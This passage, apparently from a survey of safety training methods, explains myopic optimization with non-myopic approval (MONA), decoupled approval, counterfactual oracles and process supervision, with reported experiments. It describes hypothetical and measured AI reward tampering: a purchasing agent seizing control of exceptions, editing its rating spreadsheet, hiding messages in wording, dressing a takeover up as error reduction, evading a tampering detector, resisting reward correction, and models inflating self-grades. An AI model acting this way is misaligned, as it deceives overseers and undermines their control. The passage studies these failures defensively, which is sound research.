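Actual results enter the reward if the overseer takes over after the agent's action, completes the task in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and uses the resulting reward as approval. This still blocks hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. For example, if a hack depends on a secret code in the agent's first message, an overseer who doesn't know the code can't collect the reward. But it doesn't block hacks that the overseer completes without noticing. After B, the head of purchasing would find every exception in one queue, clear it routinely, and collect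 the extra reward for the agent. The agent also has a reason to steer whoever takes over towards actions that earn reward, and Farquhar and colleagues observed this when a frozen model finished the task.

In the fifth construction, the agent itself finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be about the same as in ordinary RL. Any protection comes from what the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulated purchasing department with no staff has nobody to become dependent on the agent, so B earns no reward there. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but point out that designers could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulator.

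In the extreme case, the agent plays out the whole episode in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward. This is equivalent to ordinary RL and has none of MONA's benefits.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out which construction gives the best balance in a realistic setting. Heath has since placed learned approval models on the same spectrum.

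### Forecasters who know more than the overseer

Delegating to a stronger predictor creates a *principal-agent problem*, the economics term for the difficulty of relying on someone who knows more than you and may want something else. Traders in a prediction market, for example, want to be right about whatever settles their bets, whether or not the overseer would approve of how that result came about.

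Farquhar and colleagues are not entirely consistent about prediction markets. When they discuss how to implement approval, they list markets, tournaments and entire research projects as acceptable high-effort methods, provided nobody uses the actual outcome. When they discuss the six constructions, they warn about the same markets. In their loan example, an agent could hide the applicant's nationality in the wording of its summary, and traders might notice this and correctly predict a high reward for the decision that follows. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reinforce the hidden message.

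About three months after publishing the paper, the team took a firmer position. They said an overseer must not use a highly accurate forecast, including one from a prediction market, to learn what will happen and then rate whether the result looks good. They thought feedback about the future should reach the agent only through consequences that a trusted human can imagine and approve of.

The firmer position is right, because a sufficiently accurate forecast contains the same information as the outcome. If the head of purchasing uses a prediction market to forecast how much reward will follow from B, well-informed traders will get it right, and B will get credit for its full gain of 2.44. Having traders bet instead on whether the head of purchasing would be glad of B on reflection raises the problem of who settles the bets. If the head of purchasing does, traders will forecast the opinion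 of the person whose limited understanding the market was supposed to overcome.

Market prices can also gradually come to depend on outcomes. Traders who have seen several moves like B pay off will bid up the next one, so even a price fixed before the agent acts will reflect how earlier hacks turned out. A research team, unlike a market, can explain its reasoning, and the overseer can then refuse credit for any benefit the team can't account for.

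Forecasters can also influence the decisions their forecasts inform. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who chooses between actions using an expert's predictions of their results. An expert rewarded for accuracy gains by steering the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Hudson shows that making several experts compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive. Under MONA, similar competition might stop forecasters from favouring actions merely because they are predictable. It wouldn't solve the problem with B, which comes from an accurate forecast of reward.

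### How much the overseer may see

An overseer who sees nothing after the agent acts can make silly mistakes. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, discussed an agent booking a restaurant table online. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent needed to click "Book". For computer-using agents, Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. In this case that is the page that opens, which would make the mistake obvious.

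This is compatible with Theorem 3.1, which already allows the agent to have an incentive to control the state its action produces. Scoring the first click only after seeing how the whole booking turns out would be incompatible with the theorem.

For the purchasing agent, the immediate result of C is a database that the head of purchasing can inspect, and she might find that the agent has deleted half the suppliers. The immediate result of B is a settings page that lists the agent as the only route for exceptions. Neither result shows the extra orders that the agent will complete later, so the overseer still has to judge B without seeing them.

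The overseer can also see what has happened so far in the episode. Shah expected that after a wrong click on "Menu", the overseer would notice where the agent had ended up and approve going back, so the agent might be somewhat inefficient but would still be useful. Looking back is compatible with MONA as long as the new judgment trains only the new action. If the overseer raised the score of an earlier action because things had turned out well, later results would reinforce that action.

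The length of a step determines what counts as immediate. If a step is a single change to the settings, the overseer sees B before anyone relies on it. But the immediate result of a two-week step includes two weeks of completed exceptions, so the overseer sees the same outcome that made B attractive to ordinary RL. Shah suggested grouping perhaps a hundred small actions into one step for simple clicking, so step boundaries need to be chosen with some care.

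*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes a stricter arrangement, based on a proposal by Holden Karnofsky. The agent thinks without access to the internet or people, then proposes a step, such as sending an email or running a command. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseers pause everything and judge the step before anyone carries it out. Their judgment trains only the thinking the agent has done since the previous step.

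Here the overseers see no result. A dangerous proposal can do no harm while they review it, whereas under Shah's suggestion the action has already happened by the time anyone scores it. But the overseers have to judge a plan to clean the database without seeing the cleaned database, and they may miss a faulty command that would have been obvious from its result.

In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters simulated outcomes of an AI system's actions so that raters would stop rewarding it for telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging with hindsight can bring back multi-step hacks, so for future superhuman models it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and tackle flattery by other means.

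## Judging one action while carrying out another: decoupled approval

A MONA agent gains from influencing the overseer's judgment of an action, even when the overseer ignores the action's long-term results. It might mislead the overseer or interfere with the record of the judgment.

Suppose the head of purchasing enters her ratings in a spreadsheet that the purchasing agent can edit, and the training system reads them after each step. If the agent adds a formula that raises the next rating by 5, it receives the raised rating for that edit. Training then reinforces the edit even though she never approved of it. Myopic optimization doesn't prevent this, because the action and its reward belong to the same step.

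Judging each action before it happens would solve this. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call that human-in-the-loop approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, and consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Karnofsky's version pauses for only a small fraction of steps, which reduces the delay but leaves most steps without feedback. In *decoupled approval*, the agent carries out one action while the overseer judges another, so the agent doesn't need to wait.

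### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Most reinforcement learning research assumes that the agent always observes the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop this assumption because real feedback comes from people and machines that the agent can affect. They describe the situation as a *corrupt feedback MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for what each action leads to. The corrupt feedback version adds a *query*, which is the agent's question to the overseer, and a *corruption function* c, which can alter the answer. Each step works like this:

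1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k. With approval feedback, k is the action that the overseer will judge.
2. The overseer's true feedback is d = δ(s, k).
3. The action a moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent observes c(s′, k, d).

The corruption depends on s′, the state after the action, so an action can corrupt its own feedback. The model still contains a true reward, but the designers use it only for evaluating the agent, not for training.

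Some corruption makes learning impossible. If every rating reads 7 whatever the overseer thought, no algorithm can recover her opinion. Uesato and colleagues therefore concentrate on *additive query-independent corruption*:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

Here c(s′) is an offset that depends only on the new state. It can be any size, and the agent's action can influence it, but it must be the same whichever action the overseer judges. A button that adds 5 to every score meets this condition. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the true approval is accurate, so an agent that always takes the most approved action gets the best return.

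### Why the corruption cancels

The policy gradient version of decoupled approval, DA-PG, repeats four operations:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, and receive the possibly corrupted approval of k, which is δ(s, k) + c(s′).
4. Change the policy's parameters by α × (the approval received) × ∇log π(k | s).

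In the last line, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k in state s, and α sets the size of the update. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. A high reading therefore makes the *judged* action more likely, and the action the agent carried out gets no credit. If k were always equal to a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient method trained on approval.

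Suppose the purchasing agent can either help, by cleaning the supplier database, or tamper with the spreadsheet. Helping has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 5 to the next reading. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Action carried out | Action judged | True approval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 | 1 |
| Help | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Help | 1 | 6 |
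| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 5 |

With coupled feedback, the overseer judges the action the agent took, so only the first and last rows occur. Helping scores 1 and tampering scores 5. With decoupled feedback, all four rows are equally likely. Helping averages (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 and tampering averages (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, so helping is ahead by 1, the same margin as in true approval.

For this to work, the overseer only has to notice that the edit doesn't help with the job, as Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter. She doesn't need to recognize that it would also tamper with her ratings.

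The general proof is short. The expected update, leaving out α, is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The second term splits into a product because c(s′) depends on a, the gradient depends on k, and the agent drew a and k independently. The last factor is always zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

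Probabilities add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. An offset that applies equally to every action therefore has no net effect. The remaining term is the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

The example gives the same result. If a single parameter controls the odds of helping, then at even odds the gradient is +0.5 for helping and −0.5 for tampering. The expected update under decoupled approval is ½ × 3.5 × 0.5 − ½ × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With uncorrupted approval it is ½ × 1 × 0.5 − ½ × 0 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. With coupled feedback it is ½ × 1 × 0.5 − ½ × 5 × 0.5 = −1, so training moves quickly towards tampering.

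The cancellation holds only on average. When the agent tampers and the overseer happens to judge tampering, the reading of 5 makes tampering more likely. Bigger offsets make individual updates noisier, so training may need more data, but they don't change the average direction. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will end up with the best policy, because Uesato and colleagues can show this only under conditions that large networks don't meet.

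### The Q-learning version

Q-learning, another common family of algorithms, keeps an estimated value for each action and moves the estimate towards each new reading. The decoupled version, DA-QL, also draws the action and the query separately, but that is not enough.

Uesato and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two actions. The good action has a true approval of 1, while the bad one has a true approval of 0 and adds 10 to the reading. The agent's policy shifts during training, and when it favours the bad action, the agent takes and asks about that action more often. Over training, questions about the bad action therefore tend to coincide with inflated readings, even though the choice of which action to take and the choice of which to ask about don't affect each other. Statisticians call this *confounding* because the changing policy is a common cause of both.

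DA-QL fixes this with an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Actions that the agent rarely asks about get proportionally larger updates. Policy gradients need no separate correction because ∇log π already includes this division. With this correction and the same assumption about corruption, the difference between two actions' estimated values converges to the difference in their true approval.

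In the two-action test, Uesato and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which it preferred the good action more than 80% of the time. DA-QL did so in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it. Q-learning on coupled approval never did.

### Corruption that favours particular actions

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose the purchasing agent's formula adds 5 only to ratings of spreadsheet edits. If the agent tampers half the time, helping now scores 1 on average and tampering scores ½ × 5 = 2.5, so training reinforces tampering.

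More generally, if the agent tampers with probability p, tampering scores 5p, which is above 1 when p is above 1 in 5. If the agent starts below that threshold, training makes tampering rarer, which lowers its score further. If it starts above the threshold, training makes tampering more common, and its score rises towards 5. A larger bonus lowers the threshold. With a bonus of 100, the threshold is 1%.

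This is still better than coupled feedback, under which tampering would score 5 no matter how rare it was. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but they suggest decoupling may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. That would favour starting from a policy that rarely tampers and keeping safeguards during training.

Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. The user might start rating everything highly, which adds the same offset to every rating and cancels out. But the user's preferences might instead become simpler and easier to meet. Decoupling doesn't correct this change because it affects which actions the user approves of.

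The purchasing agent could have both effects by taking over the exceptions (B). If the head of purchasing is grateful and rates everything a little higher, the extra approval cancels out. If she instead comes to believe that the agent should control more of the process, she will rate further takeovers more highly, and training will reinforce them.

### Experiments with movable feedback

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test whether agents learn to tamper. It is a simulated 3D world where feedback reaches the agent through *registers*, which are objects in that world. The main type consists of two blocks, and the distance between them stores a number. The agent corrupts the next reading if it moves one block, and every later reading in the episode if it moves the other.

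Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment in a REALab task called Unlock Door. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

The approval came from a neural network, not from people. Uesato and colleagues trained this network on a version of the task with secure rewards, and it scored each action by how much better it was than the average action. It gave no penalty for tampering. The results, published in 2020, were averages over two training runs per method:

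| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on coupled approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on uncorrupted reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the registers, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from accidental collisions. DA-PG's rate was no higher.

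Most of the improvement came before decoupling was added. Ordinary RL here used a form of Q-learning, so the closest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents. Switching to myopic training on approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling and the correction cut it to 12%. The first drop combines the effects of two changes, a different kind of feedback and a shorter horizon.

For the approval-based methods, tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, so the gap between 18% and 6% is probably real. Returns differed by up to about 1, so we can't tell whether 13.4 and 13.7 really differ. It's less clear why DA-QL tampered more than DA-PG. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the neural network may have weakened the correction, while Shah thought the difference could be noise.

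The agents trained on coupled approval tampered when they came across a register while gathering apples. As expected of myopic agents, they didn't go out of their way to find one. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopic optimization alone may be enough if good policies never pass near a chance to tamper. But they expect real systems to use larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, and a single such action could start a long sequence that includes tampering.

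Uesato and colleagues also ran a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which they trained the approval network to penalize tampering. The policy gradient agents then tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for ordinary RL. The decoupled agent's return was slightly lower, at 13.7 against 14.4. Decoupling seems to matter most when the overseer can't be relied on to discourage tampering.

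They also tried ordinary RL with a penalty from a trained tampering detector, but the agent eventually learned to evade it. They recommend combining detection with decoupling, so that the detector discourages the tampering it catches and decoupling at least avoids rewarding the tampering the detector misses.

The proof may not cover the REALab results, because Uesato and colleagues suspect that the registers violate its assumption of uniform offsets. They also tested the algorithms in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments that satisfy the assumption. In all 1,000, DA-PG reached at least 80% of the return of the agent that supplied the approval, while the policy gradient on coupled approval did so in 35%.

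### Difficulties outside the laboratory

Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder, because she never sees the result of the action she is judging. She can't use the page a click opens to spot a mistake, a check Shah later recommended, because the page on the screen came from a different click. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer has to imagine what the judged action would have done. Their experiments didn't test how well a person could do this, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the value of every action.

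On the other hand, showing her the immediate result could let the action influence her. Careless mistakes are probably a bigger problem than this influence for routine clicks in an ordinary browser, but the influence may be the bigger problem when an agent has access to its own ratings.

Shah pointed out that although decoupled approval stops training from reinforcing tampering, the agent may have to try tampering before training can discourage it. REALab resets the registers after each episode, but nothing automatically resets a company's spreadsheet. Shah thought the tampering would probably be fine if each act did little harm. It isn't fine if a single act does permanent damage, for example if the agent rewrites the code that calculates its reward.

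Farquhar and colleagues regard decoupled approval as having a similar aim to MONA but relying on stronger assumptions. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing an action, whereas decoupling stops an action from inflating its own score. Decoupled approval already trains myopically on far-sighted approval, so a designer could add its separate query to MONA without changing the rest of the method. The overseer would then have to judge an action without seeing its immediate result.

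### Counterfactual oracles and current reward functions

Two earlier proposals also try to keep an AI system from influencing the signal that trains it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions but can still affect the world by manipulating the people who read its answers. In the paper's *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Whenever people read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

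The title of one post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, summarizes the idea. The oracle is trained on real outcomes, but only ones its answer could not have affected. The drawback is that it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits changed when a prediction became public. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a public prediction made 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

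This works for answers because hiding an answer removes its effect. The purchasing agent's actions can't be hidden in the same way, because they change the company whether or not anyone reads about them. Decoupled approval avoids this problem by training on a proposed action that the agent may never carry out.

The other proposal is *current-reward-function optimization*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses in detail. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. Rewriting the reward function doesn't raise a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the rewritten version to score it.

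However, such an agent may resist correction. In one example, an agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user will correct the function if the agent walks past them. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its present reward function will always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

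Current-reward-function optimization requires scoring an action before its effects reach the scoring system. Shah saw decoupled approval as a practical way to get something similar in deep reinforcement learning, where nobody can ask the user about every action in advance.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. The basic procedure would be simple. At each step, the model would propose two actions, the system would carry out one, and the overseer would rate the other. It remains unknown whether overseers could rate an action that isn't carried out well enough, or how often a language model's influence on its ratings would shift the ratings of all actions by the same amount.

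The closest experiment uses a different kind of decoupling, which removes a model's grades of its own work from its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks in which the models graded themselves. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarization. Removing the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though the models could remain overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a model more aware of its situation might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company deploys it.

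*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a problem that decoupling probably wouldn't solve. In standard training on human preferences, people compare responses that the model itself wrote, and their choices don't show why they preferred one to another. If the model's better responses also tend to contain a certain keyword, the reward model may learn to favour the keyword as well as the quality, and further training then reinforces the use of the keyword. Carrying out a different response wouldn't remove this distortion, because it comes from the content of the response that people are judging.

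## Rewarding the steps of the work: process-based supervision

Two years after the decoupled approval paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) called decoupling a particularly pure version of process-based feedback. People use "process-based feedback", and variants such as "process supervision", for two different things. One is a safety proposal, in which an overseer judges each step before anyone knows its consequences, and training never uses results. The other is a technique for improving reasoning, in which a model gets a score for each line of a solution. Developers who use the technique can still reward the final answer and let later rewards reinforce earlier steps, so it may provide none of the protection that the safety proposal aims for.

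### Ought's case for judging the process

*The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought, argues for process-based supervision as a safety proposal. At one end of its spectrum, training adjusts every part of a system according to how well the whole performs. At the other end, which is process-based, designers break a long task into short subtasks that each make sense alone, and people demonstrate or judge the work on each one. In the same way, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

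Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe three versions of an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. In an intermediate version, people pick several actions that look about equally good, and an opaque predictor of long-term results chooses among them.

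That middle version would be risky for the purchasing agent. If the head of purchasing thought that taking over the exceptions (B) and cleaning the database (C) were equally promising, the predictor would choose B, because B leads to more completed orders. Even a small role for outcomes can therefore favour actions that give the agent more influence whenever the overseer has no firm opinion.

Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process. For tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to train on. And a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measure if corrupting a sensor or an institution is easier than doing the job. But a process-based system may not stay process-based, because its developers can almost always improve a given metric by training all the parts together. The parts may then stop performing their original functions.

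### Karnofsky's version and Byrnes's doubts

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), which drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano and others, includes process-based supervision among the options a fictional AI company could use to make very powerful systems safe. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reconstructed Karnofsky's version after a long exchange with him. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and the proposal is occasionally judged before anyone carries it out.

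Byrnes at first found the idea unconvincing. An AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use, might print "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches". Overseers can read that sentence but not the thinking that produced it, so the printed step is itself the outcome of a hidden process.

This is a good objection to any scheme that relies on the printed steps to reveal what the AI is thinking. Ought tries to meet it by limiting how much computation happens out of sight. Karnofsky's version doesn't need to, because its protection comes from isolating the AI while it thinks and from training only that thinking. The AI is allowed to think for five hours in a way nobody can follow.

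Byrnes pointed out that training on results reinforces small, unnoticed gains in money, access or influence, and that over many rounds the AI's attempts at such gains become bolder and better hidden. Karnofsky's proposal prevents this because training never connects an action in the world with what happened afterwards. Byrnes agreed that it prevents this problem, although it also trains the AI to make its proposals look better than they are.

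He had two larger doubts. The first was that the AI might acquire long-term aims anyway. An overseer judges a step partly by what they expect to follow, so an AI that thinks about the future will predict that judgment better. An AI that *wants* certain long-term results may then score well too. For example, a purchasing agent that cared about order volume would clean the database just as readily as one that cared only about approval. Training would not penalize the aim until it led to an action the overseer disliked, and by then the damage might be permanent.

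Byrnes felt more strongly about the second doubt, that such an AI might be of little use. Suppose it is designing an aircraft and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer would have to recognize it as better than a thousand or a million similar-looking ones, which could require repeating much of the project.

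Steps meant to inform the AI are even harder to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The overseer can't check whether the AI is really unsure. Training therefore favours requests that seem informative to the overseer, which may not be the ones that would help the AI.

Byrnes's estimate of the disadvantage assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime. He allowed that there might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage, for the systems of 2023, and that people who expect AI built from language models might reach a different conclusion. Shah's suggestion of showing the overseer the history and the immediate result of each action would also supply some of the missing context, but it wouldn't show what the AI knows, so the problem with requests for information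 would remain.

When Byrnes asked about the resemblance in 2025, Shah confirmed that MONA is the same idea. Shah probably got the idea from Christiano, either directly or through Uesato. One purpose of the MONA paper was to distinguish it from other work that people call process supervision.

### Step labels for mathematical reasoning

That other work grew largely out of two papers on mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. For example, the model correctly worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days, but one of its steps said that "there are 2 days in a day".

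The researchers compared training on final answers with training to imitate human-written solutions. They also trained two kinds of reward model. An *outcome reward model* learns from whether the final answer is right. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps, which people produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In every test below, the system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or using a reward model.

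| Training | How the system chose | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
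| Imitation, then RL on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. More surprisingly, the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% means little, because raters disagreed enough that either figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 7%.

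The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

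Their RL on the process reward model was already myopic. It treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. They argue that process-based feedback removes the incentive to tamper because, if an assistant changes its user's preferences, the change doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. That is true when each reward is credited only to the step it scores, as in their RL, but labelling individual steps doesn't guarantee that rewards will be credited this way.

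Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the harder MATH dataset, models based on GPT-4, and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had reached a wrong answer.

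The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give a score of 0.77. The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions. When it chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% with an outcome reward model and 61.3% with majority voting.

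The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on the same solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels again beat outcome labels at every amount of data. They concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better.

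However, the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the step scores. The reward model was only used to choose among finished solutions, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a model learns to do when its reward depends on those scores.

The labellers also had some hindsight. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answers, and the labellers for GSM8K saw a reference solution next to the model's whole attempt. This does no harm in mathematics, because a model can't change the correct answer. But if the head of purchasing graded the agent's first move after seeing the week's results, her grade would be an outcome reward.

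### How a good-looking step can set up later reward

Ordinary RL adds up the marks for each step, so taking over the exceptions can raise the agent's total even if the overseer never looks at results. Farquhar and colleagues add that the agent then has an incentive to follow a process that both looks good and leads to high reward later.

Suppose the head of purchasing tries to prevent the takeover by marking it down. Routine work still earns 1 mark per step and handling exceptions well earns 2, but she gives a blunt proposal to put one agent in control of all the exceptions −2. If the agent presents the same change as a way to reduce errors, however, she gives it 0.9. With three later steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

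| First step | Mark for that step | Total under ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| A: routine work | 1 | 3.44 |
| B, proposed bluntly | −2 | 2.88 |
| B, presented as a way to reduce errors | 0.9 | 5.78 |

Her low mark makes the blunt proposal score less than routine work. But the later marks for handling exceptions are still worth 4.88 to an agent that can get B past her. Ordinary RL therefore reinforces whatever wording gets B past her, so the step marks make the takeover harder to recognize without making it less rewarding.

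A myopic agent does routine work, since that gets a mark of 1 and B gets only 0.9. It still has an incentive to word its proposals well, but no extra incentive when a proposal would bring it influence. If clever wording raised B's mark above 1, even a myopic agent would choose B, which would be a single-step hack.

Changing how the marks combine doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the training system multiplies them, as Lightman and colleagues do when they score a solution, so that good later steps can't make up for a terrible early one. Routine work might get 0.95 on the first step and 0.9 on each of the next three, for a score of 0.69. The well-presented takeover might get 0.9 on the first step and 0.98 on each of the next three, for a score of 0.85. Its later marks are higher because nobody else handles exceptions any more, so nobody notices the agent's mistakes. As long as later marks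 affect the credit for the first step, the agent can gain by making those marks easier to earn.

### Step labels computed from outcomes

People label steps slowly, and expert labellers are expensive. A program, by contrast, can check a final answer almost for free. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is one of several papers that therefore look for ways to produce step labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies the approach to problems that include images, explains the method behind an influential system called Math-Shepherd:

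1. Take a solution up to and including the step in question.
2. Have a language model complete it several times from that point.
3. Count how many of these continuations reach the right answer.

A step's score is the share of its continuations that succeed, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight succeed. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per problem and eight continuations per step. If each solution has ten steps, that comes to 1,200 continuations per problem.

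Such a score measures something different from whether the step is correct. A mistake that the model usually recovers from gets a high score, and a correct step that leads to a difficult calculation may get a low one. The score is an estimate of

P(final success | the problem, the steps so far, and this model continuing)

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, this is the expected return from that point, which ordinary RL uses to credit an action. The automatic label is therefore still an outcome reward, but it is given at an earlier step.

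Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds if it completes a target number of orders in a week. A labelling system runs eight continuations from each possible first move and scores the move by the fraction that reach the target. Five reach it after routine work, six after cleaning the database and all eight after taking over the exceptions, so the scores are 0.63, 0.75 and 1. Because these scores already pass later reward back to the first step, even a fully myopic agent learns to take over the exceptions.

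The connection with outcomes is harder to see once developers train a process reward model on these labels. The finished model scores a new step without running any continuations. Nothing later in the episode can change the score, so the condition in Theorem 3.1 seems to hold. But the model has learned which kinds of step tend to come before success, so it will score the takeover highly. The theorem remains true, but the takeover now earns its reward in a single step, which is why Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels from non-myopic approval.

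Newer labelling methods don't avoid this. *MM-PRM* describes methods based on Monte Carlo tree search as the most effective recent way to produce step labels at scale. These methods explore many branching continuations, but they still base their labels on which branches succeed.

Process reward models also have problems that human labels would not fix. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which they typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than critic models, language models that examine a solution and explain what is wrong with it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), step scores can make learning more efficient, but a model trained directly on them may exploit quirks of the reward model, raising its scores without improving its reasoning.

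These problems are likely to be worse for agents that act in the world, because the value of a step such as centralizing the exceptions depends on what the company wants, whereas a line of a calculation is either valid or not. A critic with written instructions probably suits MONA better than a reward model trained on successful continuations, because it can give a low score to a step that usually leads to success. The fixed Gemini model that scored the agent's tests in the MONA experiments was a critic of this kind.

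## What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments, each with a multi-step hack that earns high reward and that a researcher can easily recognize. In two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, completes two-step episodes. The third is a gridworld with episodes of up to 50 steps.

In the main comparisons, the MONA agent and the ordinary RL agent received the same rewards, but only ordinary RL passed later rewards back to earlier steps. To detect hacking, the researchers compared each agent's *observed reward*, the score used in training, with its *ground-truth reward*, a separate measure of what they wanted. An agent that hacks gets a high observed reward and a poor ground-truth reward.

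### Tests that are too easy to pass

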